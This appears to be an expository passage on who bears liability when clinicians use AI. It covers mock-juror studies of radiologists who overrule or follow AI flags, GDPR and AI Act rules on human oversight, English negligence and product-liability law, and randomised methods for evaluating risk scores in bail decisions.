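Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied how 1,334 American adults judged malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality that turned out to be lung cancer. As Xi and Shroff (2025) explain in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*, participants answered only one question, yes or no, about whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

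Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a study in which researchers varied what participants read about AI. In the stroke case, 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. That rose to 73% when an AI had found the bleed, but did not change significantly when the AI had also missed it (50%). In the lung case, 79% sided with the patient if the AI had found the abnormality, compared with about 65% if it had missed it or there was no AI.

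Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" and suggests that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right. But some of the extra blame may be reasonable, because a flag is a warning. A radiologist who dismisses a flag has more reason to suspect a bleed than one who never received a flag. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, ignoring a good warning makes her more blameworthy.

Some participants also read about the AI's error rates. When the AI had missed the abnormality too, the researchers told one group that its *false omission rate*, the share of scans it cleared that were abnormal, was 1%. Only 34% of this group sided with the stroke patient, and 56% with the lung patient. Participants may have reasoned that an abnormality must be hard to see if such an accurate program missed it.

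When the AI had found the abnormality, another group learned its *false discovery rate*, the share of flagged scans that were in fact normal. Knowing that this rate was 50% made participants more sympathetic to the radiologist. It may not justify that sympathy, since half of the flagged scans really were abnormal. The marked films in the earlier tumour example had the same 50% chance of showing a tumour, far above the 5% that justified a CT scan. The radiologist's own reading might considerably lower the chance that a flagged scan is abnormal, but a 50% false discovery rate is a poor reason to dismiss a warning about bleeding in the brain.

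### Does a second look help the defence?

In a follow-up, Bernstein's team tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient therefore received a blood-thinning drug, which made the bleed worse and caused permanent brain damage.

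For half of the participants, the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag. For the other half, the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it twice. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

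AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the figure for two readings was close to the earlier figure for cases without AI. The second reading therefore seems to have removed most or all of the AI penalty, though this compares participants from different experiments.

It isn't clear why the double reading helped. The radiologist looked at the scan twice, but also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, and the researchers acknowledge that the early opinion may be what helped. Adding a radiologist who reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's flag could separate the two effects.

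Participants probably thought that a radiologist who received a warning and looked only once had been careless. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports a different suggestion, that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but this doesn't fit the story, in which the radiologist contradicted the machine.

The patient received the same wrong report and suffered the same injury in both versions. The researchers expect double reading to reduce automation bias and improve accuracy, but only "theoretically", because the experiment did not test radiologists. The trial that varied whether clinicians saw an AI's opinion first or second found no significant difference. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer, and that each practice must weigh the extra time against the lower legal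 risk.

### Following the AI's treatment advice

AI can also advise doctors on treatment, and it may recommend something other than standard care. Some legal scholars have worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following such advice even when it was good. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested this with American laypeople, who could serve as jurors, and German doctors, who could serve as the court-appointed experts German judges rely on. They also included German laypeople to help separate the effects of nationality and profession.

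Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's usual AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. Ella was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings were:

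| AI's advice and doctor's decision | American laypeople | German doctors | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. None showed a significant difference between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice.

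The American results are easier to understand when grouped by the dose Ella received, because a doctor who rejected standard advice gave a nonstandard dose, and one who rejected nonstandard advice gave the standard dose. The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points with or without that support. A doctor who rejected standard advice had neither advantage. A doctor who received nonstandard advice had the AI's support if she accepted it and the standard dose if she rejected it, so her choice made little difference to the rating.

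Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as "statistically equivalent". Their test counts two averages as equivalent if they differ by less than half a standard deviation, which is about 0.8 points for the Americans. That margin is larger than the 0.71-point difference between accepting and rejecting standard advice, which they treat as important. A safer conclusion is that any penalty for following nonstandard advice is probably small. For the Americans, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 points in favour of rejecting such advice to 0.41 points in favour of accepting it.

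The final analysis covered 1,202 American laypeople, 248 German doctors and 1,358 German laypeople, or 57% of those who took part. The rest failed attention checks or did not finish. The doctors came from four academic hospitals and may have had less specialist and courtroom experience than court-appointed experts. The American result matches that of an earlier study that used the same story, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is unknown whether the result holds for other illnesses and treatments.

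### What happens to the machine's share of the blame?

Participants in the drone study held the AI about as responsible as its developer. A court can't hold an AI responsible, since it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as one in which an AI deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

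Among the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both of their cases, 36% initially gave the AI some of the fault. Three participants who judged a case about a leaked manuscript began with identical answers but changed them differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, later | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
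| Another | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Another | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One moved the AI's whole share of fault to the company. Another increased everyone's share in proportion, and the last shifted fault from the company to the user and the victim.

The AI had received some fault in 97 judgments. In 71 of these (73%), at least part of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company, and the user's share rose in 48. If one instead expects everyone's share to grow in proportion, the user or the victim received more than expected in only 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Which measure is better depends on whether the company should be responsible for everything its AI does.

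The experiment had no group that answered twice without the new instruction, so some of the changes may reflect people's inconsistency or second thoughts about the case rather than the removal of the AI.

### The incentive to agree with the machine

Mock jurors seem to judge a radiologist more leniently for agreeing with the AI when it flags something, and for keeping a record of having looked twice, though neither necessarily helps the patient. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". Patients then suffer anxiety and undergo unnecessary tests.

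A rough calculation suggests how strong the incentive might be. The 5% threshold in the tumour example assumed a miss was 19 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Suppose the radiologist judges how bad a miss is only by her chance of losing a lawsuit over it, and jurors treat her as they treated the radiologist in the brain case. Her chance of losing rises from 56% without AI to 73% after a flag, which makes a miss about 25 times as bad as an unnecessary scan and lowers her threshold to about 4%. If the AI has cleared the film and jurors will hear that its false omission rate is 1%, her chance of losing falls to 34% and her threshold rises to about 8%.

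These changes are moderate for one decision, but they would affect every film she reads. If her estimate of the chance of a tumour already takes the flag into account, lowering her threshold as well counts the same warning twice.

Lawsuits also give a biased picture of the doctor's judgment. If she correctly dismisses 100 false alarms and wrongly dismisses one real bleed, only the patient with the bleed has reason to sue her for dismissing a flag, so the jury will hear only about the flag that was right. Disclosing the AI's false discovery rate partly corrects this, because jurors learn what share of its flags are false, but her own record of overruling the AI would be more informative. If only a tiny share of the flags she overrules are real bleeds, her overrides may be doing patients more good than harm.

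Radiologists have less reason to fear that jurors will blame them for a cancer that the AI also misses. The British breast-screening readers caught far fewer of these cancers with AI prompts than without them. Yet in Bernstein's experiment, people were no more likely to blame a radiologist who missed an abnormality along with the AI than one who missed it without AI. Fear of lawsuits may therefore make radiologists more careful about overruling a flag, but it is unlikely to make them search harder when the AI flags nothing.

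Hospitals could also easily exploit the legal protection that a second look brings. A hospital might require radiologists to record an opinion before they open the AI's result, but give them only five seconds to form it. If jurors learned only that the radiologist had read the scan twice, the hospital would gain legal protection without giving patients a careful independent reading. Recording how long each reading took would make this harder to hide.

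### From vignettes to verdicts

Vignette studies can show whether one detail affects people's judgment, because participants are randomly assigned to different versions, but they are much worse at predicting how often patients would win in court. Participants in the radiology studies read a short description and answered alone, without hearing expert witnesses argue about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both the original American study of chemotherapy advice and its replication, says in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that liability also depends on expert testimony and on how jurors interact at trial.

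Group decisions can greatly magnify a difference in individual judgments. Suppose a court draws 12 jurors at random from people like those in the double-reading study. With one reading, each juror has a 75% chance of siding with the patient, so the chance that at least seven initially do so is 94%. With two readings, each has a 53% chance, and the chance of such a majority falls to 47%. If the initial majority usually got its way, the second reading would matter much more than the 22-point difference suggests. But discussion might instead remind jurors that both readings were wrong.

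Vignettes also state as fact things that the parties at a trial would dispute. Participants knew that the radiologist had read the scan twice, whereas a real jury might have to infer this from the software's log. Participants also knew that the AI had been right, but real jurors would know that too by the time of a trial, so hindsight is present in real cases as well as in vignettes.

Jurors may also care about who ends up paying. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by showing participants how their division of fault would translate into money. Some learned of legal thresholds at which a small change in fault can sharply change what the victim receives. Only 10 of their 258 judgments crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 by people who had not heard of one. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to receive compensation, and gave the same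 reasons as before. However, no real money was at stake, and participants never met an injured person.

Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, but vignette studies could still influence the result, since a settlement depends partly on what each side expects a jury to do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the double-reading study, told Penn State that such findings can help stakeholders decide whether to settle a case, buy an AI product or direct doctors to follow a certain workflow. A hospital that believes the results may pay more to a patient whose radiologist overruled a correct flag, and may tell its radiologists to overrule fewer flags.

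## Whom does the law hold liable?

The involvement of a system's user can affect which legal rules apply, such as whether a bank must let a refused applicant contest its decision. It can also affect who pays when somebody is hurt. A user can change which rules apply without becoming liable herself. For example, a radiologist's signature may take a program outside the rules on automated decisions, but her liability for the program's mistakes depends on how carefully she acted.

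### When does a score count as the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The limits are tighter for decisions based on health data.

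A human who takes part in the original decision may therefore keep it outside Article 22, while human review afterwards is one of the safeguards that the article requires.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, which was decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

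The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would not have had to explain it because it would not have made a decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

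The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender must draw on a score. An average across all applicants could be misleading. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have low scores, and it refuses 99% of them. It examines the other half carefully and refuses 40%. On Douer and Meyer's measure, the lender's staff have about 59% of the responsibility, but they make almost no difference to anyone with a low score. The court's approach of looking at what usually follows a low score suits those applicants better.

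In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, but not to treat it as the deciding factor. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it. Such reasons are weaker evidence of independent judgment than they seem, since a judge can write them after the score has influenced her.

### What makes human involvement meaningful?

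In February 2026, the UK replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with provisions from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under these provisions, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

British organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use health data remain under stricter limits, so the test still matters to hospitals. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, still refers hospitals to Article 22 of the UK GDPR in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, but the current rules are in Articles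 22A to 22D.

Requiring "meaningful" involvement partly addresses Baum and Laux's complaint that a rubber stamp would satisfy Article 22, but it is still hard to prove that someone's involvement was meaningful. A reviewer who changes 1% of decisions may be clicking "accept" without reading, or the program may be right 99% of the time. The time she spends on each case and her response to planted errors would be better evidence than her override rate alone.

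These rules also give organisations a reason to add a human decision-maker, whether or not that improves the decisions. If the human's involvement is meaningful, the people affected lose the special rights that apply to automated decisions. Crootof and colleagues list this kind of regulatory arbitrage among the ways the law encourages organisations to keep humans in the loop.

### The duty to make oversight possible

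Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to *high-risk* systems, whether or not a person takes part in each decision. This legal category includes many systems used for credit scoring, recruitment and medical diagnosis. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

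The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Normally, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. For most other high-risk systems, a person on the loop can be enough.

Article 14 leaves many details of oversight to the provider and the hospital. It sets no minimum time for a check, and the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that awareness of automation bias may not prevent it. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that an overseer needs to know why an AI agent proposes an action and whether anyone can reverse it. They say she also needs time to consider the action and a power to refuse it that the agent cannot bypass. Without these, they argue, a required review mainly shields the company from liability.

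The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a patient can't rely on Article 14 to show that a hospital's program should have been easier to oversee.

### Software that a doctor can check

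In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a program's recommendations can determine whether the law treats it as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes from this category some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. The software must be intended to let them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images.

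A program that marks chest X-rays is therefore a medical device, even if it explains its results clearly. A program that reads a patient's notes and recommends antibiotics might be excluded from the device definition if it shows the test results and guidelines behind its recommendation. The FDA previously expected excluded software to offer a list of options, but in January 2026 it relaxed its approach to programs that offer a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

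Like Baum and Laux's test for complementary judgment, this test concerns what the doctor could check in principle. A doctor who never opens the guidelines relies on the program as much as she would on one she couldn't check, but her failure to check doesn't make the program a device.

### Following wrong advice

Suppose a program leaves a film unmarked, the radiologist signs a clean report, and the patient turns out to have a tumour. To succeed in a negligence claim under English law, the patient would have to prove a duty of care, a breach of the standard of care, causation and damage. American malpractice claims require broadly the same elements.

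A clinician's duty of care is easy to establish. NHS Resolution advises that all clinicians who use AI for care, diagnosis or treatment owe this duty to the patient.

The *standard of care* comes from two English cases. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what she did. Under *Bolitho* (1997), a court can reject those doctors' opinion if it doesn't withstand logical analysis. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) considers how existing law applies to AI. This legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group chaired by a senior judge, is not binding, but Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) predicts that it will influence courts.

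Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that the *Bolam* test is likely to remain central for doctors. It adds that a doctor who doesn't understand a tool well enough, or doesn't properly oversee its output, risks a finding of negligence. Under *Bolam*, following wrong advice from a tool is not negligent in itself. Signing a report that misses a tumour is probably negligent if a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour on the film, but probably not if it was so faint that competent colleagues would also have missed it.

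*Bolam* could weaken the standard if bad habits spread. If most radiologists started skimming unmarked films, a defendant could call experts who did the same. The patient would then have to rely on *Bolitho*, and could argue that skimming makes no sense if one in 82 unmarked films shows a tumour.

To prove *causation*, he must show that careful reading would probably have led to a better result, meaning a chance above 50%. A claim can fail on this point even when the doctor was clearly careless. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a patient that a lump was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by nine months. The delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42% to 25%. The patient lost because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment, and English law doesn't compensate patients for losing a smaller chance of recovery.

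The patient's claim against the radiologist depends on what would have happened if she had read the film carefully. He doesn't have to prove that the program misled her, or explain her carelessness in any other way. The program's influence matters if he sues the developer instead, because the developer can argue that she would have missed the tumour even without the program.

Finally, the patient must have suffered *damage*. If another doctor found the tumour a week later and the delay made no difference to his health, he has little or nothing to claim. If the delay did harm him, compensation should put him, as far as money can, in the position he would have been in with careful treatment.

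### Rejecting right advice

If the program marks the tumour and the radiologist dismisses the mark, her duty is the same, and the fact that the mark was correct doesn't prove she was negligent. The patient must show either that no responsible body of radiologists would have dismissed it on the evidence she had, or that the reasons such a body would give for dismissing it are illogical.

The earlier figures suggest how strong her reasons should be. To lower the chance of a tumour on a marked film from 50% to 5%, the threshold for a CT scan, she would need to see signs at least 19 times as common on films without a tumour as on films with one. English courts don't use such a formula, but under *Bolitho* they can consider whether experts properly weighed the risks and benefits.

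Causation may be easier to prove than in the first case. If she had accepted the mark, she would have ordered a scan, which would probably have found the tumour. The patient must still show that earlier treatment would have helped.

The case is harder if the radiologist never opened the program's result, because she might say that she would have dismissed the mark anyway. In *Bolitho*, a doctor failed to attend a child who was struggling to breathe, and said that she would not have put a tube in his airway even if she had come. The House of Lords considered both whether she would have inserted the tube and whether failing to insert it would have been negligent. So if dismissing the mark would have been negligent, a radiologist can't escape liability by saying that she would have dismissed it.

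A doctor might even be negligent for not using AI. Mills & Reeve describe the taskforce's example of a radiologist who fails to use a highly effective tumour-detection system that could have been bought at reasonable cost. In most hospitals, though, radiologists don't decide what to buy. If managers refused to pay for the system, a claim against the hospital would make more sense.

Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, warns in *Closing the AI liability gap* that doctors risk a claim if they reject good AI advice or follow bad AI advice. It says they could become a "liability sink" for errors in software they don't control.

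The bind is less severe in law than it appears, because courts ask whether the doctor acted reasonably on what she knew. But patients sue after bad outcomes, and even a doctor who wins has to go through the case. The "AI penalty" that Bernstein found among mock jurors matters less in England, where judges decide almost all negligence claims without a jury.

### The hospital

In practice, a radiologist employed by the NHS is unlikely to pay the compensation herself. Her employer is *vicariously liable* for her negligence at work, and NHS Resolution's schemes cover its clinical negligence claims. This applies even if she used an AI tool that the hospital hadn't approved, provided she used it to care for NHS patients as part of her job. The schemes don't pay for her defence if prosecutors charge her with a crime based on gross negligence, and the Uber case shows that prosecutors sometimes charge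 the human operator of an automated system.

A hospital can also be liable for its own failings, such as buying a program without checking that it works, failing to train staff, or giving radiologists too little time to read each film. The radiologist may have done her best in these conditions, so a patient who looks only at her conduct could sue the wrong party.

The taskforce adds that an NHS trust has a *non-delegable duty* to its patients. The trust can hand work to someone else but remains liable if they do it carelessly. It therefore can't defeat a claim by showing that the program's developer was at fault, although it can ask a court to make the developer contribute to the damages.

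A non-delegable duty saves patients from having to work out which company made the mistake, but it does not guarantee compensation. It normally requires making sure that people take reasonable care. In a case like the rare tumour missed between two audits, there may have been no breach.

Some scholars would hold hospitals liable for autonomous AI as if it were an employee. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, notes that this would give hospitals an incentive to vet their systems and give patients a defendant able to pay. It might also discourage hospitals from using good systems or make them spend too much on monitoring. Iong would keep doctors primarily responsible when AI only assists them and make organisations more responsible as the AI becomes more autonomous.

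### The developer

A patient could instead sue the developer for negligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce considers developers more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. If a radiologist signs each report, the developer can try to argue that the radiologist should have caught the program's mistakes, but it can't argue this if the program files reports by itself.

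Product liability is another route, but Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 fits software poorly. Clyde & Co suggest that a scanner with built-in AI might be a product under the Act, while a chatbot might not. The same diagnostic model could therefore be covered when built into a machine but not when a hospital uses it over the internet, a distinction that makes little sense to an injured patient. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the Act's definition of a product.

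The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product however the company supplies it. The patient must normally prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

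A third party's contribution to the harm, such as the radiologist's, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The manufacturer can try to recover part of the money from the radiologist's employer, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that dispute to be settled. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by software updates under its control.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. As with a BCI decoder, one wrong answer doesn't prove a defect. A manufacturer might argue that users could expect safety only when a trained radiologist checked the output. That argument would be weaker if the manufacturer knew that radiologists rarely had time to check.

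The European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, allowed courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's output. It would probably not have helped the radiologist's patient, because its preamble excluded cases in which a person considered the AI's advice and then acted, on the grounds that such harm could be traced to a human act. That reasoning was too optimistic, because the radiologist's signature doesn't show whether the program's advice affected what she signed.

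### Few cases so far

Because claims about clinical AI are still new, NHS Resolution asks hospitals to report potential ones early. It says case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for doctors who use AI. It expects patients to sue NHS organisations far more often than they sue developers.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a widely cited decision about AI advice outside medicine, a passenger relied on a chatbot's incorrect information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger C$812, as Medsker and Virmani describe. But the chatbot advised the passenger directly, with no employee involved, so the case offers little guidance on the liability of a doctor who passes on wrong AI advice.

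Evidence may be a problem in the first medical cases. According to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce expects experts to test AI systems by reviewing prompts and trying different scenarios, and it thinks causation will be no harder to prove than in other cases. This seems reasonable for the AI system's part in a decision, provided the hospital knows which version it was using. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record the version, as well as doctors' reasons for following or overriding recommendations.

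### Regulate the person and the machine together

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers often fall into what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker sees that algorithms lack some human ability, adds a person who has it, and assumes that the combination will have the strengths of both. But the combination creates new problems, such as automation bias. Crootof and colleagues propose that regulators say what the person is for and then regulate the whole system, including its design, its users and the organisation around it. Their models for this include the regulation of railways and nuclear reactors.

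If a radiologist's role is to catch errors, for example, a regulator could require that she have enough time per film, access to earlier scans and a practical way to reject a draft. If her role is to explain the diagnosis to the patient, she may need less time with the film but more information about how the program works. A clear role would also help a court. The radiologist would know what she had to do, and the hospital could not claim afterwards that she was responsible for everything.

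One objection is that a regulator would have to assess each combination of program, staff and workplace, and reassess it when the software changed. That effort is easier to justify for a nuclear reactor than for a program that sorts appointment requests. Regulators could reserve detailed rules for the most dangerous uses, but they would need to know in advance which uses those were.

A stated role could also make scapegoating easier. If a radiologist's official role is to catch errors, every error she misses looks like her failure. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to recognise how different human-in-the-loop arrangements limit what a person can do, so that it doesn't blame people for failures beyond their control. The hospital should therefore have duties that accompany the radiologist's role, and she should have a defence if the hospital didn't meet them.

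Better regulation also doesn't compensate anyone when a well-run system fails. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), a British report, covers accountability, organisational governance and device safety. Medical Protection welcomed the commission's recognition that doctors could become a liability sink, but criticised the report for making no specific recommendations on product liability law. The government has accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

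### Divide liability by contribution to risk

Another proposal is to make each party pay according to how much it increased the risk. It draws on English cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had inhaled asbestos while working for several careless employers, and scientists couldn't tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held an employer liable if its carelessness had materially increased the risk. In *Barker* (2006), it decided that each employer should pay damages only in proportion to its share of the total risk.

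Suppose a diagnostic program would miss 20 of every 1,000 tumours even when used carefully. The developer carelessly releases a faulty update, which causes another 40 misses, and the hospital's failure to give radiologists enough time causes 40 more. Nobody can tell which of the 100 misses had which cause. If a patient's tumour was missed, there is a 40% chance that the developer harmed him and a 40% chance that the hospital did. He can't prove his case against either on the balance of probabilities, even though there is an 80% chance that one of them harmed him.

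| Rule | Developer and hospital pay | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causation | Nothing | 100% |
| Liability by share of risk | 40% each | 20% |
| Full liability for increasing the risk | 100% between them | Nothing |

Dividing liability by risk is sensible here because, over 100 such patients, the developer and the hospital would each pay for about as much harm as they caused. Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce sees no reason why *Fairchild* could not apply to AI when the ordinary test is impractical. It says the same of a separate rule for cases in which several wrongdoers each contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway.

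An English court might, however, think that a missed tumour is closer to *Wilsher* (1988) than to *Fairchild*. In *Wilsher*, a premature baby went blind after receiving too much oxygen, but he also had four other conditions that could have caused blindness. The House of Lords held that he could not win merely by showing that the hospital had increased the risk. In *Fairchild*, every employer had exposed the workers to the same substance, whereas a faulty update and a rushed reading are different kinds of cause.

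Dividing liability also makes it harder for patients to recover in full. If the developer in the example goes bankrupt, the patient receives only the hospital's 40%. Parliament reversed *Barker* for mesothelioma within months, so that a victim could recover everything from any one liable employer, who could then claim the other employers' shares from them. The same rule for AI would protect patients better, but a hospital responsible for a small part of the risk might have to pay the share of a developer that no longer exists.

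The hardest problem is measuring the user's contribution. Suppose the program alone would miss 100 of every 1,000 tumours, a careful radiologist working with it would miss 20, and a tired one would miss 60. The tired radiologist prevented 40 misses compared with the program alone, but caused 40 compared with a careful radiologist. Negligence law compares her with the careful radiologist, and if the hospital's shifts made her tired, some or all of those 40 extra misses should count against the hospital. A court would need to know how well the program and the radiologist perform separately and together, and few hospitals have measured all three.

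## How can one tell whether the person and the system decide better together?

A hospital that wants to measure a radiologist and a program, separately and together, needs more than the program's accuracy on old films. That accuracy doesn't show what the program will do for patients, because a prediction affects them only when somebody acts on it. Even a perfect program is useless if the radiologist ignores it, and a mediocre one helps if it catches the tumours she tends to miss.

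The user's decisions also determine which outcomes anyone sees. The hospital learns whether the spot was a tumour if she orders a biopsy, but it may never find out if she sends the patient home. The problem is easiest to explain with bail decisions, where researchers have studied it most.

### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a judge has to decide whether to release an arrested man on his promise to return or require cash bail, which he must deposit before leaving jail. The man has two *potential outcomes*. Y(0) is 1 if he would offend again if released without bail, and 0 if he would not. Y(1) is defined the same way for the case where the judge requires bail. The effect of bail on him is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Unlike a structural causal model, this notation needs no equations for how the judge or the man behaves.

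If a defendant stays in jail, nobody will know what he would have done outside. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, where the decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed. Say a judge releases 700 of 1,000 people and 140 of them offend again. Those 140 releases were mistakes in hindsight, but the number of people she required to pay bail unnecessarily could be anything from 0 to 300.

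The other 300 might not have behaved like the 700. She required bail from them because they seemed riskier, perhaps for reasons that no record contains, such as how they behaved in court. A risk score is just as hard to assess, because one can check its predictions only for the people she released.

### Cancelling the unknown part

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of this problem with a randomised experiment. A computer calculates a risk score for every case. The judge makes all the decisions herself, but sees the score in only a random half of the cases.

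The cases in each half fall into four groups, which can be written as shares of the total:

| | Would stay out of trouble if released | Would offend again if released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | G (observed) | F (observed) |
| Judge requires bail | U (not observed) | Not observed |

The judge's error rate is F + U, the share of releases that went wrong plus the share of unnecessary bails. Let the subscript 1 stand for cases with the score and 0 for cases without it. Chance decided which cases went into which half, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released, *p*, is the same in both, apart from random variation. Therefore

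G<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>1</sub> = *p* = G<sub>0</sub> + U<sub>0</sub>,

which rearranges to

U<sub>1</sub> − U<sub>0</sub> = G<sub>0</sub> − G<sub>1</sub>.

The change in the error rate is then

(F<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>1</sub>) − (F<sub>0</sub> + U<sub>0</sub>) = (F<sub>1</sub> − F<sub>0</sub>) + (G<sub>0</sub> − G<sub>1</sub>).

Everything on the right-hand side is observable. (The journal version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), prints the middle step with the wrong sign, but its final formula is correct.)

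Suppose that without the score the judge releases 700 of 1,000 people, of whom 560 stay out of trouble and 140 offend again. With the score she releases 720 of another 1,000, of whom 590 stay out of trouble and 130 offend again. She has made 10 fewer bad releases. She must also have imposed 30 fewer unnecessary bails, because she released 30 more people who stayed out of trouble. Her error rate without the score could have been anywhere from 17% to 44%, but in every case it is 4 percentage points lower with the score.

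Some people will think one mistake is worse than the other. If an unnecessary bail is *w* times as bad as a bad release, one multiplies G<sub>0</sub> − G<sub>1</sub> by *w*.

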